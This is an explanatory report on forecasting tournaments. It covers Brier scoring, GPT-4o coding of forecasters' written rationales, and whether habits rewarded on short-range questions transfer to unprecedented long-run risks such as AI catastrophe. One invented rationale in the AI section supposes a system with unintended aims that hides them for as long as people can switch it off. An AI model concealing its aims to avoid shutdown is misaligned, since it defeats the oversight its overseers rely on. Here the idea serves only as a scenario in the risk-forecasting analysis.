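# Forecasting habits rewarded on short-range questions and their reliability on unprecedented long-run risks

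## How forecasts and their written reasons are scored

In a forecasting tournament, many people assign probabilities to the same future events, and the organisers score those probabilities once the outcomes are known. The most studied tournament ran from 2011 to 2015 under the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community. Its questions concerned elections, wars, treaties and prices, and stayed open for weeks or months. Entrants could attach a rationale, a short written explanation, to each probability. They wrote hundreds of thousands of these, giving researchers a large set of explanations that could each be matched to a probability and, eventually, an outcome.

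After the first year, the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, set apart its 60 top performers. By the fourth year the group had grown to about 180, according to *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022). These were the first superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in tournaments of short-range questions. Superforecasters have since given probabilities for very different events, including human extinction from AI. The tournaments show which habits of reasoning went with accuracy on questions that closed within months, but not whether those habits help, do nothing or do harm on a question about the year 2100. Even stating that second problem precisely requires some technical concepts.

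### A question and its score

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes the tournament question "Will six-party talks with North Korea resume before 1 January 2014?" and its detailed criteria. For a "yes", representatives of all six governments had to meet simultaneously, at an event officially described as a resumption of the talks. The rules also defined "before" to the second. To resolve a question is to apply such criteria after the deadline and record a 1 if the event happened or a 0 if it did not. The criteria are this precise because two people who disagree about everything else should still record the same number.

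On 20 December 2013, one entrant put the chance at 2%, writing that time was running out and that Washington still wanted nuclear weapons on the agenda, which Kim Jong Un had shown no sign of accepting.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked on the same problem for weather forecasts, and the usual score carries his name:

$$\text{Brier score} = (\text{forecast} - \text{outcome})^2$$

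Lower scores are better. If the talks stay suspended, the 2% forecast scores (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004. If they resume, it scores (0.02 − 1)² = 0.9604, close to the worst possible score. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. An older version adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", so it runs from 0 to 2. Mellers, Stone and colleagues use this version in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. In their example, a 75% forecast of something that then happens scores 0.125, while the formula above gives 0.0625.

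The squaring has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but reports *q*. The score to expect is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The forecaster cannot change the last term. The first is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

Raw scores still mislead because some questions are easy, and a near-zero score is little evidence of skill when everyone scored near zero. Karvetski, Huang and their co-authors therefore compare each forecast with the median of the eleven forecasts that other people made just before it. If that median was 10% when the entrant said 2%, and no talks followed, the crowd's score would be 0.0100 and the entrant would beat it by 0.0096. To rank people over a season, the researchers average each person's daily scores over the life of a question,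 standardise the result against everyone else on that question, and then average across questions.

### From a paragraph of reasons to a correlation

A rationale feature is any property of the written reasons that researchers can code and compare with accuracy. The most important ones here concern where a forecaster starts. Karvetski and colleagues (2022) give the example of a question on whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile between June and September 2019. One forecaster wrote that Kim "goes to great lengths" for attention when he feels ignored. This forecaster took the inside view, reasoning only from the details of the case. Another took the outside view, noting that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. The outside view relies on a reference class (some papers say "comparison class"), which is the set of past cases that resemble this one. A reference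 class yields a base rate, which is how often such events have happened. Choosing the class takes judgment, and the same researchers concede that a shrewd reading of one unusual leader will sometimes be more accurate than a base rate from a class that lumps together cases with little in common.

People used to code rationales using a rulebook. In 2022 the researchers trained a classifier on 200 rationales, half of which used a reference class, and had it estimate the probability that any new rationale did so. For the 2026 study they used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave it each forecast and rationale along with plain-English descriptions of sixty features, and it scored each feature 0 for no evidence, 1 for partial or mixed evidence, or 2 for clear evidence. "Statistical Reasoning", for example, applies when a forecaster looks to past occurrences or data, perhaps by forming a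 comparison class and deriving a base rate. The researchers coded 55,463 rationales this way. They then correlated each feature with accuracy twice, once across individual forecasts and once after averaging over everything each person wrote in a season. The second correlation is usually much larger because even a perfectly judged 10% forecast scores badly one time in ten, and averaging reduces the effect of that luck.

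The coding is usable but noisy. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on whether a feature was present in 82% of cases. The 2022 classifier's scores correlated at only .52 with human ratings of the same thing. Rationales are also imperfect records of thought, because people leave out what they can't put into words and add justifications afterwards.

A bigger limitation is that the correlation between a reasoning habit and accuracy depends on the questions asked. Suppose two forecasters answer a hundred questions about whether something will change. One leans towards the status quo and says 5% every time, while the other says 20%. If 5 of the changes happen, their average Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.07, so the lean towards no change goes with accuracy. If 30 happen, the scores are 0.2725 and 0.22, and the same lean goes with error, though neither forecaster has reasoned any differently.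 The sign of the correlation depends on whether more or less than 12.5% of the changes happened in that batch, and coding the written reasons more carefully won't show what the sign would be in another.

The correlation between a feature of the written reasons and accuracy does vary between tournaments. In the 2022 study, tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" correlated with accuracy at .17 in a 2019 tournament and at .03, indistinguishable from zero, in the 2011–2015 one. The researchers suspect that ground rules and incentives explain such differences. Something similar seems to hold for language models. Karkar and Chopra (2025) found that the models' forecasting ability varied sharply with a question's domain and framing. However, a composite of the sixty features, fitted to the 2011–2015 data, kept most of its predictive power on new questions that resolved in the summer of 2025.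 This is decent evidence that the composite is robust across years and formats, though these questions also resolved soon.

### Four habits

The following invented examples illustrate the four habits at issue, using the question of whether a central bank will abandon its currency peg within three months.

A status-quo forecast is a prediction that things will stay as they are until the question closes. Forecasters usually support it with a base rate drawn from how long things have already stayed that way. For example, a forecaster might write, "The peg has held for 44 quarters in a row, so I start at about a 2% chance that it breaks in the next one."

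*Conservative updating* means changing a probability in small steps as news arrives. For example, a forecaster might write, "The finance minister's resignation is bad for the peg, so I'm raising my estimate that it will break from 4% to 6%."

Unlike the first habit, *anchoring on a reference class* uses cases from elsewhere, and the forecaster adjusts the number only slightly for the particulars. A forecaster might write, "Of 40 currency pegs that lost reserves this fast, 6 broke within three months. That is 15%, and I lower it to 12% because this bank holds more gold."

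*Discounting novel mechanisms* means giving a causal path little weight because nobody has ever observed it produce the outcome in question. One example is "A rumour on a payments app could drain the reserves over a weekend, but no peg has ever gone that way, so I give it next to nothing."

The evidence for the four habits is uneven. "Statistical Reasoning" captures much of the first and third but doesn't distinguish between them. Researchers can measure the second directly from the average size of a person's updates, without analysing the text. None of the sixty features codes the fourth. The closest are "Speculative Terms", which covers speculation with words like "could" and "might", and "Wildcards", which covers explicit mentions of rare but consequential events. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues expected "Speculative Terms" to go with inaccuracy and "Wildcards" with accuracy, and the project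 trained forecasters to think about wildcards. The claim that tournaments favour people who dismiss unfamiliar mechanisms may well be right, but it is partly an inference from the other three habits and has less evidence behind it.

### A long horizon is one thing, an unprecedented event another

People who doubt that tournament skill extends to questions about the far future often conflate two problems. The security-policy site Lawfare lists them separately: forecasts become less accurate once questions reach several years ahead, and there may be no way to construct a base rate for a rare or unprecedented event.

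The horizon is the time between a forecast and the date on which its question resolves. Base rates can be excellent even when the horizon is long. The 2019 tournament asked whether an earthquake of magnitude 8.5 or stronger would strike anywhere in the world within about five months. If the deadline were 2100 instead, the record of past earthquakes would be just as useful. But forecasting the status quo becomes much less reliable over long horizons. If an arrangement has a steady 2% chance of ending each year, "no change" is a good forecast for next year, but the chance that the arrangement ends within fifty years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A forecaster who relies on the base rate would therefore predict change over that period. Long horizons are a problem mainly because rates drift and forecasters can't learn from their mistakes for decades.

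Events that depend on a novel mechanism are hard to forecast even if the deadline is next month, because the reference class is empty or several candidate classes give very different answers. "This has never happened" is true both of events that never will happen and of events about to happen for the first time.

Crossing the two distinctions gives a grid.

| | Familiar mechanism | Novel mechanism |
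|---|---|---|
| **Short horizon** (weeks to about a year) | Ordinary tournament questions, such as the six-party talks | The first weeks of COVID-19 |
| **Long horizon** (five years or more) | Political forecasts over five to twenty-five years | Human extinction from AI |

Two other cases are harder to place in the grid. Forecasts of AI progress made since 2022 mostly fall between the two rows, and they mix the extension of known trends with abilities no machine had shown before. The nuclear chain reaction belongs in the right-hand column, but the physicists who argued about it in the 1930s had no closing date, so its row depends on which question we assume they were answering. Even COVID-19 was only partly novel, since there had been pandemics before. The grid is useful mainly for explaining failure in the bottom-right cell. Forecasts there could fail because of the long horizon or the lack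 of precedent, and comparing them with the two neighbouring cells, which each have only one of these difficulties, may show which is responsible.

### Carrying over, fading and reversal

Suppose a feature was associated with higher accuracy on tournament questions, and researchers code it the same way on another kind of question. The feature *carries over* if it is still associated with higher accuracy, *fades* if it is no longer related to accuracy, and *reverses* if it is associated with lower accuracy.

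A correlation carries over if it keeps its old sign and is clearly distinct from zero, and it reverses if it is equally distinct from zero but has the opposite sign. Fading is harder to establish, because small samples and sloppy coding also push correlations towards zero. Claiming it requires enough data that a correlation of the old size would have been detectable.

Testing whether a reasoning habit improves accuracy requires many outcomes. Ten thousand rationales about a single event share one outcome. If the event doesn't happen, everyone who gave it a low probability scores well, so any phrase that cautious people favour will correlate with accuracy. The same phrases will correlate with error if the event happens. Neither result reveals much about the habit. An event that happens after a 2% forecast also doesn't prove that a habit which helps on short-range questions hurts on long-run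 ones, since one in fifty such events should happen if the forecasts are well calibrated. Famous warnings that experts dismissed and that came true are a biased sample. Distrust of new mechanisms is bound to look terrible in them, so a fair count has to include the warnings that came to nothing.

Few data sets outside the tournaments meet this standard. The next best evidence comes from comparing groups of forecasters known to reason in different ways, or comparing forecasters with a mechanical rule such as "predict no change". These comparisons provide some evidence about the habits, but they cannot isolate the effect of a single feature.

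### Why a question about extinction has no ordinary score

In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who studies forecasting, describes asking for the likelihood of human extinction from particular causes by various dates, and asking separately about catastrophes. The separation matters for scoring because survivors of a catastrophe could record it as a 1, meaning it happened, while extinction would leave no one to record it.

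If forecasters can receive a Brier score only when humanity survives, the score is no longer a proper scoring rule for questions about human extinction. A forecaster who reports a probability *q* of extinction can only receive a score of (*q* − 0)², which is lowest when *q* is zero, whatever the forecaster believes.

Even without that obstacle, others would remain. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) points out that resolution may take decades, which is too late to guide policy, and that the relevant probabilities often lie below 1%. The Brier score barely distinguishes between forecasts that low. By the (*q* − *p*)² term above, saying 0.1% when the truth is 1% worsens the score by an average of only 0.000081 per question, although the two numbers might justify very different budgets. A forecaster who says 1% would need roughly 2,000 independent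 questions, each with a true chance of 1%, to lead one who says 0.1% by two standard errors, and extinction provides only one question.

Karger and colleagues favour reciprocal scoring as a substitute. Organisers split proven forecasters at random into separate teams and ask each team to predict the other team's median forecast, so feedback on a 25-year question comes within days. The researchers acknowledge that this measures "only intersubjective truth" and want it treated as an imperfect proxy. If both teams discount novel mechanisms, they will predict each other well and score highly whether or not the discount is justified, so the method cannot detect an error that all the forecasters share.

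They also propose clusters of early-warning questions, which resolve within a few years and receive ordinary Brier scores. In the simplest version, informed observers choose the questions by hunch. Whether a question is related to the long-run risk is then a matter of judgment, and the observers bring to that judgment the same habits this report examines.

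## What the 2011–2015 intelligence tournament rewarded

Much of the evidence for these habits comes from IARPA's 2011–2015 tournament, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). IARPA launched it after the National Academy of Sciences stressed the need to track the accuracy of intelligence analysts' secret probability estimates. Five university-based teams competed to gather and combine forecasts. Mellers and colleagues, who belonged to the Good Judgment Project, report that their team beat the other four two years in a row.

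To enter ACE, forecasters needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of tests. Almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. Correlations from ACE therefore describe differences among educated volunteers rather than the general public. A habit that nearly all of them shared couldn't show up in those correlations, even if it helped a lot.

### The CHAMPS KNOW training

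In the first season, the project randomly assigned forecasters to a course in probabilistic reasoning, a course in scenarios, or no training. The scenario course taught people to imagine new futures and use decision trees. The probability course taught them to consider comparison classes, extrapolate persistent trends, average several estimates and allow for the passage of time. In the second season, the project kept only the probability course.

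The researchers also developed a ten-item checklist called CHAMPS KNOW, which Karvetski and colleagues (2022) reproduce. The letters of CHAMPS stand for comparison classes, hunting for information, adjusting forecasts, models, post-mortems on earlier forecasts, and selecting which questions to answer. KNOW covers political analysis and stands for knowing the power-players, learning the norms of institutions, taking other perspectives, and thinking about wildcards.

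Base rates come first on this list, but it includes no advice to dismiss what forecasters haven't seen before. The "other perspectives" item is about looking for blind spots that upset expectations, such as revolutions and technologies, and the "wildcards" item is about considering black swans. If accurate forecasters in ACE did discount novel mechanisms, they didn't learn to do so from this list.

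### How sixty marks become one score

Karvetski and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to carry out the most detailed study of the ACE rationales. They call their sixty features Explanation Quality Markers, and they recorded in advance whether they expected each one to be associated with accuracy, inaccuracy or neither.

The project's files contain 424,764 rationales. The researchers kept the first rationale each person wrote on a question, if it had at least ten words and the question had a yes-or-no answer. They coded the remaining 55,463, which cover 368 questions. The ten-word rule mostly removed boilerplate ("Affirming prior forecast" alone appears more than 37,000 times). Keeping only first rationales matters more here, because it excludes nearly everything people wrote while changing their minds. The coded rationales are short, with a median of 35 words.

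GPT-4o gave all sixty marks for a rationale at once. When the researchers had it give one mark at a time on a sample of 500 rationales, only 59.6% of the marks stayed the same, and it marked 497 of the 500 as having a clear mismatch between forecast and rationale. So the mark for each feature depends partly on which other features are on the list.

The researchers dropped ten features that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales. One was "Fermi Breakdown", which means splitting a problem into parts and estimating each. Many people approach questions about AI catastrophe this way, but we can't tell from ACE whether it helps.

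To turn the remaining fifty marks into a single number, the researchers used LASSO, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero. In its standard form it chooses the weights β that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

Here *y* is the accuracy of forecast *i*, and *x* is its score on feature *j*, measured in standard deviations. The first term is the ordinary prediction error. The second adds a penalty of λ for every unit of weight, so a feature keeps a weight only if it reduces the prediction error by more than the penalty it adds.

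A model with fifty inputs can fit noise, so the researchers divided the questions into five groups, fitted the weights on four, and predicted accuracy in the fifth, repeating this until they had tested every group. Because they divided by question, they never fitted the model on forecasts from the questions used to test it. To predict a forecaster's overall accuracy, they instead divided the 1,770 combinations of person and season that had enough rationales.

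The composite score, which is the predicted accuracy, correlated with actual accuracy at .19 for single forecasts and .51 for forecasters. A composite the researchers built from older text-analysis tools correlated at .06 and .39. Squaring the first two correlations shows that the score is associated with about 4% of the variation in accuracy for single forecasts and 26% for forecasters. The written reasons are therefore much more useful for identifying good forecasters than for judging whether a particular forecast will be accurate.

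### Which features carried weight

The table below shows the weights that matter most for the four habits. Each weight is the change in predicted accuracy when a mark rises by one standard deviation and the other marks stay fixed. The two columns use different accuracy scales, so the sizes of the weights in a row aren't comparable.

| Feature | Weight, single forecasts | Weight, forecasters |
|---|---:|---:|
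| Forecast and Rationale Align | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| Timing | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Inevitable or Impossible | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Statistical Reasoning | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Wildcards | 0 | 0 |
| Speculative Terms | −0.007 | −0.008 |
| Abstract Reasoning | −0.003 | −0.010 |
| Causal Reasoning | −0.003 | −0.010 |
| Extreme Confidence | −0.019 | 0 |
| Inside View | 0 | −0.027 |
| Simplification Bias | −0.005 | −0.036 |

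The largest positive weight belongs to "Forecast and Rationale Align", which is unrelated to base rates. It means that the forecaster's number matches their words, so someone who writes "very unlikely" doesn't then enter 40%. Almost every rationale has this feature to some degree, and its weight probably reflects poor forecasts from the few that lack it.

"Statistical Reasoning", which covers base rates and reference classes, gets very little weight. "Inside View", which applies when a forecaster ignores precedent altogether, is nearly its opposite and has one of the larger negative weights for forecasters. LASSO often puts the weight on one of two inputs that carry much the same information, so the small weight on "Statistical Reasoning" doesn't mean the outside view was useless. The results suggest that ignoring precedent was associated with poor accuracy, and that statistical reasoning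 beyond considering precedent added little.

"Causal Reasoning" means naming a driver of the outcome and building it into the forecast. GPT-4o found it in 77% of rationales, compared with 19% for "Statistical Reasoning". Its weight is negative in the model, which holds the other features fixed. Among forecasters equally free of bias and equally attentive to deadlines, those who wrote more about causes did slightly worse. But Karvetski and colleagues (2026) report that no feature in the analytical family, which includes "Causal Reasoning", correlated negatively with accuracy when taken alone, so the data don't show that causal arguments are inaccurate in general.

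"Abstract Reasoning" covers arguments about why something would happen, or about distant goals, rather than how it would happen. Its weight is small and negative, like that of "Speculative Terms".

The strangest pair of marks is "Extreme Confidence" and "Inevitable or Impossible", which describe nearly the same behaviour but have weights with opposite signs. A rationale gets the first for stating that events "will" or "will not" happen, and the second for calling the outcome inevitable or impossible. Perhaps GPT-4o gave the second only when something concrete ruled the event out, such as a parliament that would not sit again before the deadline. It's also possible that one weight is correcting for the other, as happens in regressions with overlapping inputs, and that neither sign means much alone.

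Mentioning rare events, or "wildcards", got no weight in either model, although the researchers had expected it to be associated with accuracy. They found no clear reward for it, but no penalty either, which is some evidence against the idea that ACE favoured people who refused to consider unlikely events. The evidence is thin, because a forecaster can mention a wildcard without giving it a high probability.

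All these weights are most informative at the low end of the range. When the researchers sorted single forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score, average accuracy relative to the crowd rose by 0.09 Brier points from the lowest group to the third lowest. It rose by 0.01 within the middle three groups and by 0.02 within the top three. For forecasters, the corresponding gains were 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08 on the standardised scale, so the score remained informative further up the range. The composite is good at identifying careless rationales, but it does little to show which of two forecasts with careful rationales will be more accurate.

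### Comparison classes, "however" and the past tense

Before researchers could use language models to mark text, they used word lists and small classifiers, and base rates were more prominent in their results. In the ACE data, Karvetski and colleagues (2022) found that use of a comparison class had a correlation of .32 with a forecaster's yearly accuracy, higher than any other text measure they tried. In the 2019 tournament, where the forecasters were workers from the online platform Mechanical Turk, the correlation was .18.

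Length may explain part of the link between comparison classes and accuracy. In the 2019 data, longer rationales scored much higher on the use of comparison classes (the correlation with word count was above .70), and word count correlated with accuracy at .12. Still, the use of comparison classes predicted accuracy significantly better than word count did in both tournaments.

The same study suggests that people's own reports are a weak measure of how they reason. In the fourth season of ACE, forecasters ticked a box to say whether they had considered a comparison class. Their answers correlated with accuracy at only .15, compared with .33 for the classifier's output, and with that output at .29. Chang and colleagues had relied on such boxes in 2016 when they found that people who used comparison classes more often did better.

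*Dialectical complexity* predicted accuracy almost as well, with correlations of .28 in ACE and .20 in 2019. It measures how much a writer weighs conflicting considerations, which shows in words like "however". Adding reasons on one side ("moreover") is a different kind of complexity, and in 2019 it predicted accuracy no better than word count. Dialectical complexity doesn't favour the status quo, because someone who expects upheaval can weigh objections as thoroughly as someone who doesn't. Of the habits ACE rewarded, it therefore seems among the more likely to help on other subjects.

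Accurate forecasters also wrote more about the past and less about the future. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, found the same on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site separate from ACE. They suggest that past events are more reliable evidence. They compared the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate users who had written enough to analyse. The accurate group also used more numbers, quoted outside material more often and made more statements that a classifier labelled uncertain.

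They also trained a model to tell the two groups apart from short phrases. Among its strongest cues, "there is no", "they won't", "don't see" and "it seems unlikely" pointed to accurate forecasters, while "there will be" and "he will" pointed to inaccurate ones. "Will continue to" and "will still be" also pointed to inaccurate forecasters, even though they express status-quo forecasts. The problem may therefore have been flat assertion about the future, whether or not the forecaster expected change.

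### Small, frequent updates

Atanasov and colleagues reported in 2020 that more accurate forecasters tended to update more often and by smaller amounts. Karvetski and colleagues (2026) build on this finding. Across three pairs of adjacent seasons, they found that the average size of a person's updates predicted accuracy about as well as the composite, with a mean correlation of .57 against .55. Smaller updates went with better scores. Accuracy in the previous season was a better predictor than either, at .70.

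Some of the apparent benefit of updating in small steps may come from effort. People who forecast more often on a question also made smaller changes each time, and the number of forecasts per question predicted accuracy almost as well as the size of the changes did, at .52. These comparisons also used an accuracy measure that pulled a forecaster's score towards zero for every question they skipped, which probably raised its correlation with anything that reflects effort.

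The format of the questions also rewarded frequent small updates. Suppose an event has the same small chance of happening each day, adding up to a 10% chance over the 100 days before the question closes. The right forecast then falls by about a tenth of a percentage point each day the event doesn't happen. Someone who tracks this perfectly will make many tiny updates without learning anything except that time has passed. The follow-up rationales in ACE frequently cited the passage of time, which fits this pattern. The forecaster-level score averages over every day a question is open, so people scored better by keeping their forecasts current.

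ACE's results support small, frequent updates when news arrives in small pieces and a deadline is approaching. They give less guidance when a trend breaks and a large update is correct.

### How much the mix of outcomes could explain

The mix of outcomes affects which habits look accurate, so the weights might reflect the mix in ACE rather than the quality of anyone's reasoning. This worry has some force because a forecaster's score depends only on the probability given and the outcome. A feature of the written rationale can therefore predict accuracy only by correlating with better probabilities.

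Comparing each forecast with the crowd removes part of the problem. If the crowd says *m*, the entrant says *f*, and a share *p* of such events happen, then the entrant's average advantage is

$$(m-p)^2-(f-p)^2$$

If a crowd forecasts 10% on every question and an entrant always says 4%, the entrant gains 0.0036 per question when 4% of the events happen and loses 0.0036 when 10% happen. In both cases, at least nine questions in ten end without the event. At the level of single forecasts, a lean towards the status quo is therefore rewarded only if the crowd expects too much change, even when most questions end in no change.

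The forecaster-level scores offer less protection against rewarding people who give a question no thought. They compare each person with the average score on a question, and a few people who gave high probabilities to things that never happened can worsen that average. Anyone who avoids such mistakes will look good by comparison, whether or not they thought about the question.

Some features look more exposed to this than others. "Timing" often means noting that little time remains, which is an argument for no change. "Inevitable or Impossible" is also suspect, because most claims that an event is impossible will come true in any batch where most events don't happen. Among the older text measures, the use of negations best predicted the accuracy of single forecasts, although its correlation was only .03.

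Other results don't fit the idea that ACE simply rewarded low numbers. If it had, raising a baseline should have made forecasts less accurate. But "Adjusting Up", which means starting from a baseline and raising it, went with accuracy, at .15 for forecasters, though the researchers had expected the opposite. "Confirmation Bias" and "Forecast and Rationale Align" carry some of the larger weights, and neither favours predicting change or predicting no change.

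The mix of outcomes could plausibly explain much of the weight on "Timing" and "Inevitable or Impossible", and some of the weight on "Inside View", because precedent usually implies a low probability. It's a poor explanation for the features that concern coherence and bias. Refitting the weights with change and no-change outcomes counted equally would show which weights keep their signs.

### Good reasoning and the appearance of it

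None of these correlations shows that the habits cause the accuracy. Clever, diligent people might cite base rates and also forecast well without one causing the other. Forecasters were randomly assigned to training, which allows a partial test. Karvetski and colleagues (2026) compared 214 newcomers who received the probability course with 199 who received no training. The trained group scored higher on "Statistical Reasoning", "Fact Based" and three related features, even after the researchers controlled for the length of the rationales.

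However, the two groups' accuracy was nearly the same. Pooled over three seasons, the trained group averaged −0.12 on the standardised scale and the untrained group −0.13. The sample is small, and other analyses of ACE did find a benefit. Karvetski and colleagues (2022) estimated it at 0.09 standard deviations, about half the effect of working in a team. But in the newcomer sample, training changed how people wrote without reliably changing how well they forecast. This should lower confidence that adding a base rate to a written explanation improves the forecast.

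Human readers' ratings of rationales predicted accuracy only weakly. In the final season, forecasters rated the usefulness of other people's rationales from 1 to 5, using the CHAMPS KNOW checklist as the standard. Across the 5,190 rationales with enough ratings, the average rating correlated with the accuracy of the forecast at .07, compared with .23 for the composite. Readers preferred long rationales, and their ratings correlated at .62 with the square root of the word count, but length had almost no relation to the accuracy of a single forecast. Readers also gave almost no weight to "Extreme Confidence", which had the largest weight of any feature in the regression that predicted accuracy.

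The comparison is somewhat unfair to the readers, who saw only the rationale, while GPT-4o also saw the probability. Readers can't give a mark such as "Forecast and Rationale Align" without knowing the probability. Even so, the readers agreed only modestly with one another about which arguments were good, with an average correlation of .33 between pairs, although they were all forecasters who shared a checklist and had answered the same questions. This matters for debates about AI risk, where a reader often has to rely mainly on a long, detailed argument.

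### The transfer to questions from 2025

GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, so they may well include the outcomes of the ACE questions. If they do, GPT-4o might mark a forecaster as overconfident only because the forecast turned out to be wrong. To rule this out, Karvetski and colleagues (2026) applied the ACE weights, without refitting them, to a separate experiment whose questions resolved in the summer of 2025.

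Forecasters estimated quantities by giving a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile for each. The researchers scored each percentile with a rule that penalizes errors more heavily in the less likely direction. If a forecaster puts the 25th percentile at 80 and the true value is 100, the penalty is 0.25 × 20 = 5. If the true value is 60, the penalty is 0.75 × 20 = 15, because the forecaster had given a value below 80 only a 25% chance. The researchers then ranked forecasters within each question.

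The composite correlated with accuracy at .16 for single forecasts and .46 for forecasters, close to the .19 and .51 from ACE. Readers did much better than in ACE, with helpfulness ratings that correlated with accuracy at .19 for single forecasts, slightly higher than the composite, but only .33 for forecasters.

This result makes the simplest version of the no-change explanation less likely, because a question about a quantity has no "no" answer that forecasters could favor by giving low probabilities. The explanation is still possible, though, because most quantities stay near their current value over a few months, and a forecaster who predicts this will usually do well.

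The test's 42,809 rationales concern only 24 questions, so a few surprising outcomes could have changed the result considerably. The forecasts were also short-range again. If the researchers collected them after registering the experiment in March 2025, none looked more than about six months ahead. It is impressive that the weights held up in two data sets more than ten years apart, but neither data set includes forecasts made ten years ahead.

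### Two careful arguments about AI, marked by hand

The following example illustrates how the features apply to the long-run question of whether AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity before 2100. Both rationales are invented, and the marks come from reading the published definitions, not from running GPT-4o.

One forecaster says 20% and writes: "Several companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at all intellectual work. If they succeed, a system could end up with aims its developers never intended, because training shapes behaviour directly and aims only indirectly. It might hide those aims for as long as people can switch it off. Any of these steps could fail, but I can't justify a chance lower than 20% that they all hold."

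Another forecaster estimates 1% and writes: "No technology has ever killed a tenth of humanity, and past predictions that one was about to do so have failed. Governments have usually tightened controls after smaller accidents. That record puts me well below 1%, and I go up to 1% because this technology is changing unusually fast."

| Feature | Sign of weight in ACE | Argument for catastrophe (20%) | Dismissal (1%) |
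|---|---|---:|---:|
| Forecast and Rationale Align | Positive | 2 | 2 |
| Timing | Positive | 0 | 0 |
| Inevitable or Impossible | Positive | 0 | 0 |
| Statistical Reasoning | Barely positive | 0 | 2 |
| Speculative Terms | Negative | 2 | 0 |
| Abstract Reasoning | Negative | 2 | 1 |
| Causal Reasoning | Negative | 2 | 1 |
| Inside View | Negative | 2 | 0 |
| Extreme Confidence | Negative | 0 | 1 |

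The dismissal scores better on five features and worse on one. The low score is debatable and comes more from the 1% figure than from the prose. The dismissal would very likely score higher on a composite that used the ACE weights.

Most of that advantage comes from the subject. Nobody can cite past cases of AI killing a tenth of humanity, so a forecaster who takes the possibility seriously has to describe a mechanism and use words like "could" and "might". Both lower the forecaster's score, whether the argument is right or wrong. "Timing" helps neither side, because nobody can write that time is running out when decades remain.

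Neither rationale is careless. If both would rank in the upper two thirds of the ACE rationales, the gap between their composite scores would predict only a very small difference in accuracy, even on ACE's own questions.

The marks are also easy to change. Suppose the first forecaster opened with a reference class, such as the fate of other large animals after humans arrived on their continents, and adjusted to the same 20%. "Inside View" would fall to 0 and "Statistical Reasoning" would rise to 1 or 2. The dismissal would lose much of its lead, although the first forecaster's probability and reasons for worry would be the same. None of the sixty features measures whether large animals or earlier technologies are the better comparison, so a reader would have to judge that.

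## The argument that rewarded habits reverse

ACE's weights would very likely rank the invented 1% dismissal of AI catastrophe above the 20% argument for it. A bolder claim is that this ranking should be reversed, and that the habits that made forecasters accurate about elections and treaties make them worse at judging unprecedented dangers. The case for this claim combines parts from different writers and runs roughly as follows.

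1. Tournament questions tend to close before the change they ask about has happened, so leaning towards the status quo pays. Far more changes over decades, so the same lean costs accuracy.
2. Tournaments hardly test whether someone can tell a small risk from a negligible one, although the difference becomes enormous over a lifetime.
3. Only survivors can read the record of past catastrophes, so base rates for extinction come out too low.
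4. Experts who never raise an alarm look better than their careful colleagues until disaster strikes. Choosing people by their track record therefore means choosing people who will miss it.
5. No collection of past cases contains an event that depends on a novel mechanism. Anticipating one takes a theory of how it would happen, and the rewarded habits leave little room for theory.

Some of these premises are much stronger than others, and a few would show only that the habits fade.

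### How often things change

Suppose a forecaster gives the same probability *p* to every question in a batch, and a share *b* of the events happen. Saying *p* instead of *b* worsens the forecaster's average Brier score by (*p* − *b*)².

Suppose the forecaster studies each case, arrives at 30%, and then halves it to 15% to favor the status quo. If 10% of the changes happen, halving cuts the excess loss from 0.04 to 0.0025. If 40% happen, halving raises it from 0.01 to 0.0625. Halving helps whenever the share of changes that happen, *b*, is below three quarters of the original forecast, *p*, or 22.5% in this example.

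A lean towards no change can therefore go from helping accuracy to hurting it, but a higher rate of change isn't enough to cause this. If half of the changes happen and the forecaster's first guess is 80%, halving it to 40% still cuts the excess loss from 0.09 to 0.01. The lean hurts only when first guesses are too low, or so slightly too high that the cut leaves them further from the truth.

There is decent evidence that first guesses are often too high. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, the error that a lean towards the status quo corrects. *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)*, an early guide for amateurs, recommends "a conscious status quo bias" as one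 of a few tools that help novices against weak competition. If the habit works by offsetting a common mistake, it should still help on long-run questions to the extent that people make the same mistake there. Friedman's result makes this more plausible, but it doesn't show that people exaggerate dangers with no precedent.

Over long horizons it also becomes unclear what the habit of predicting the status quo recommends. In *Rock is Strong*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks what odds someone who believes that nothing ever changes would give on no country of at least five million people falling into dictatorship in the next ten years. Suppose a hundred such countries each have an independent 0.5% chance of falling per year. Each has about a 5% chance of falling within the decade, but the chance that at least one falls is over 99%. A forecaster who always predicts the status quo does well on a question about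 one country but terribly on a question about all of them, while one who compounds the base rate across countries and years does well on both.

More change over long horizons therefore makes forecasts worse when people predict the status quo without allowing for time, but not when they work from rates. Neither result settles a question like extinction from AI, which has no batch of similar events and so no *b* to compare with *p*.

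### Small risks over three months and over a lifetime

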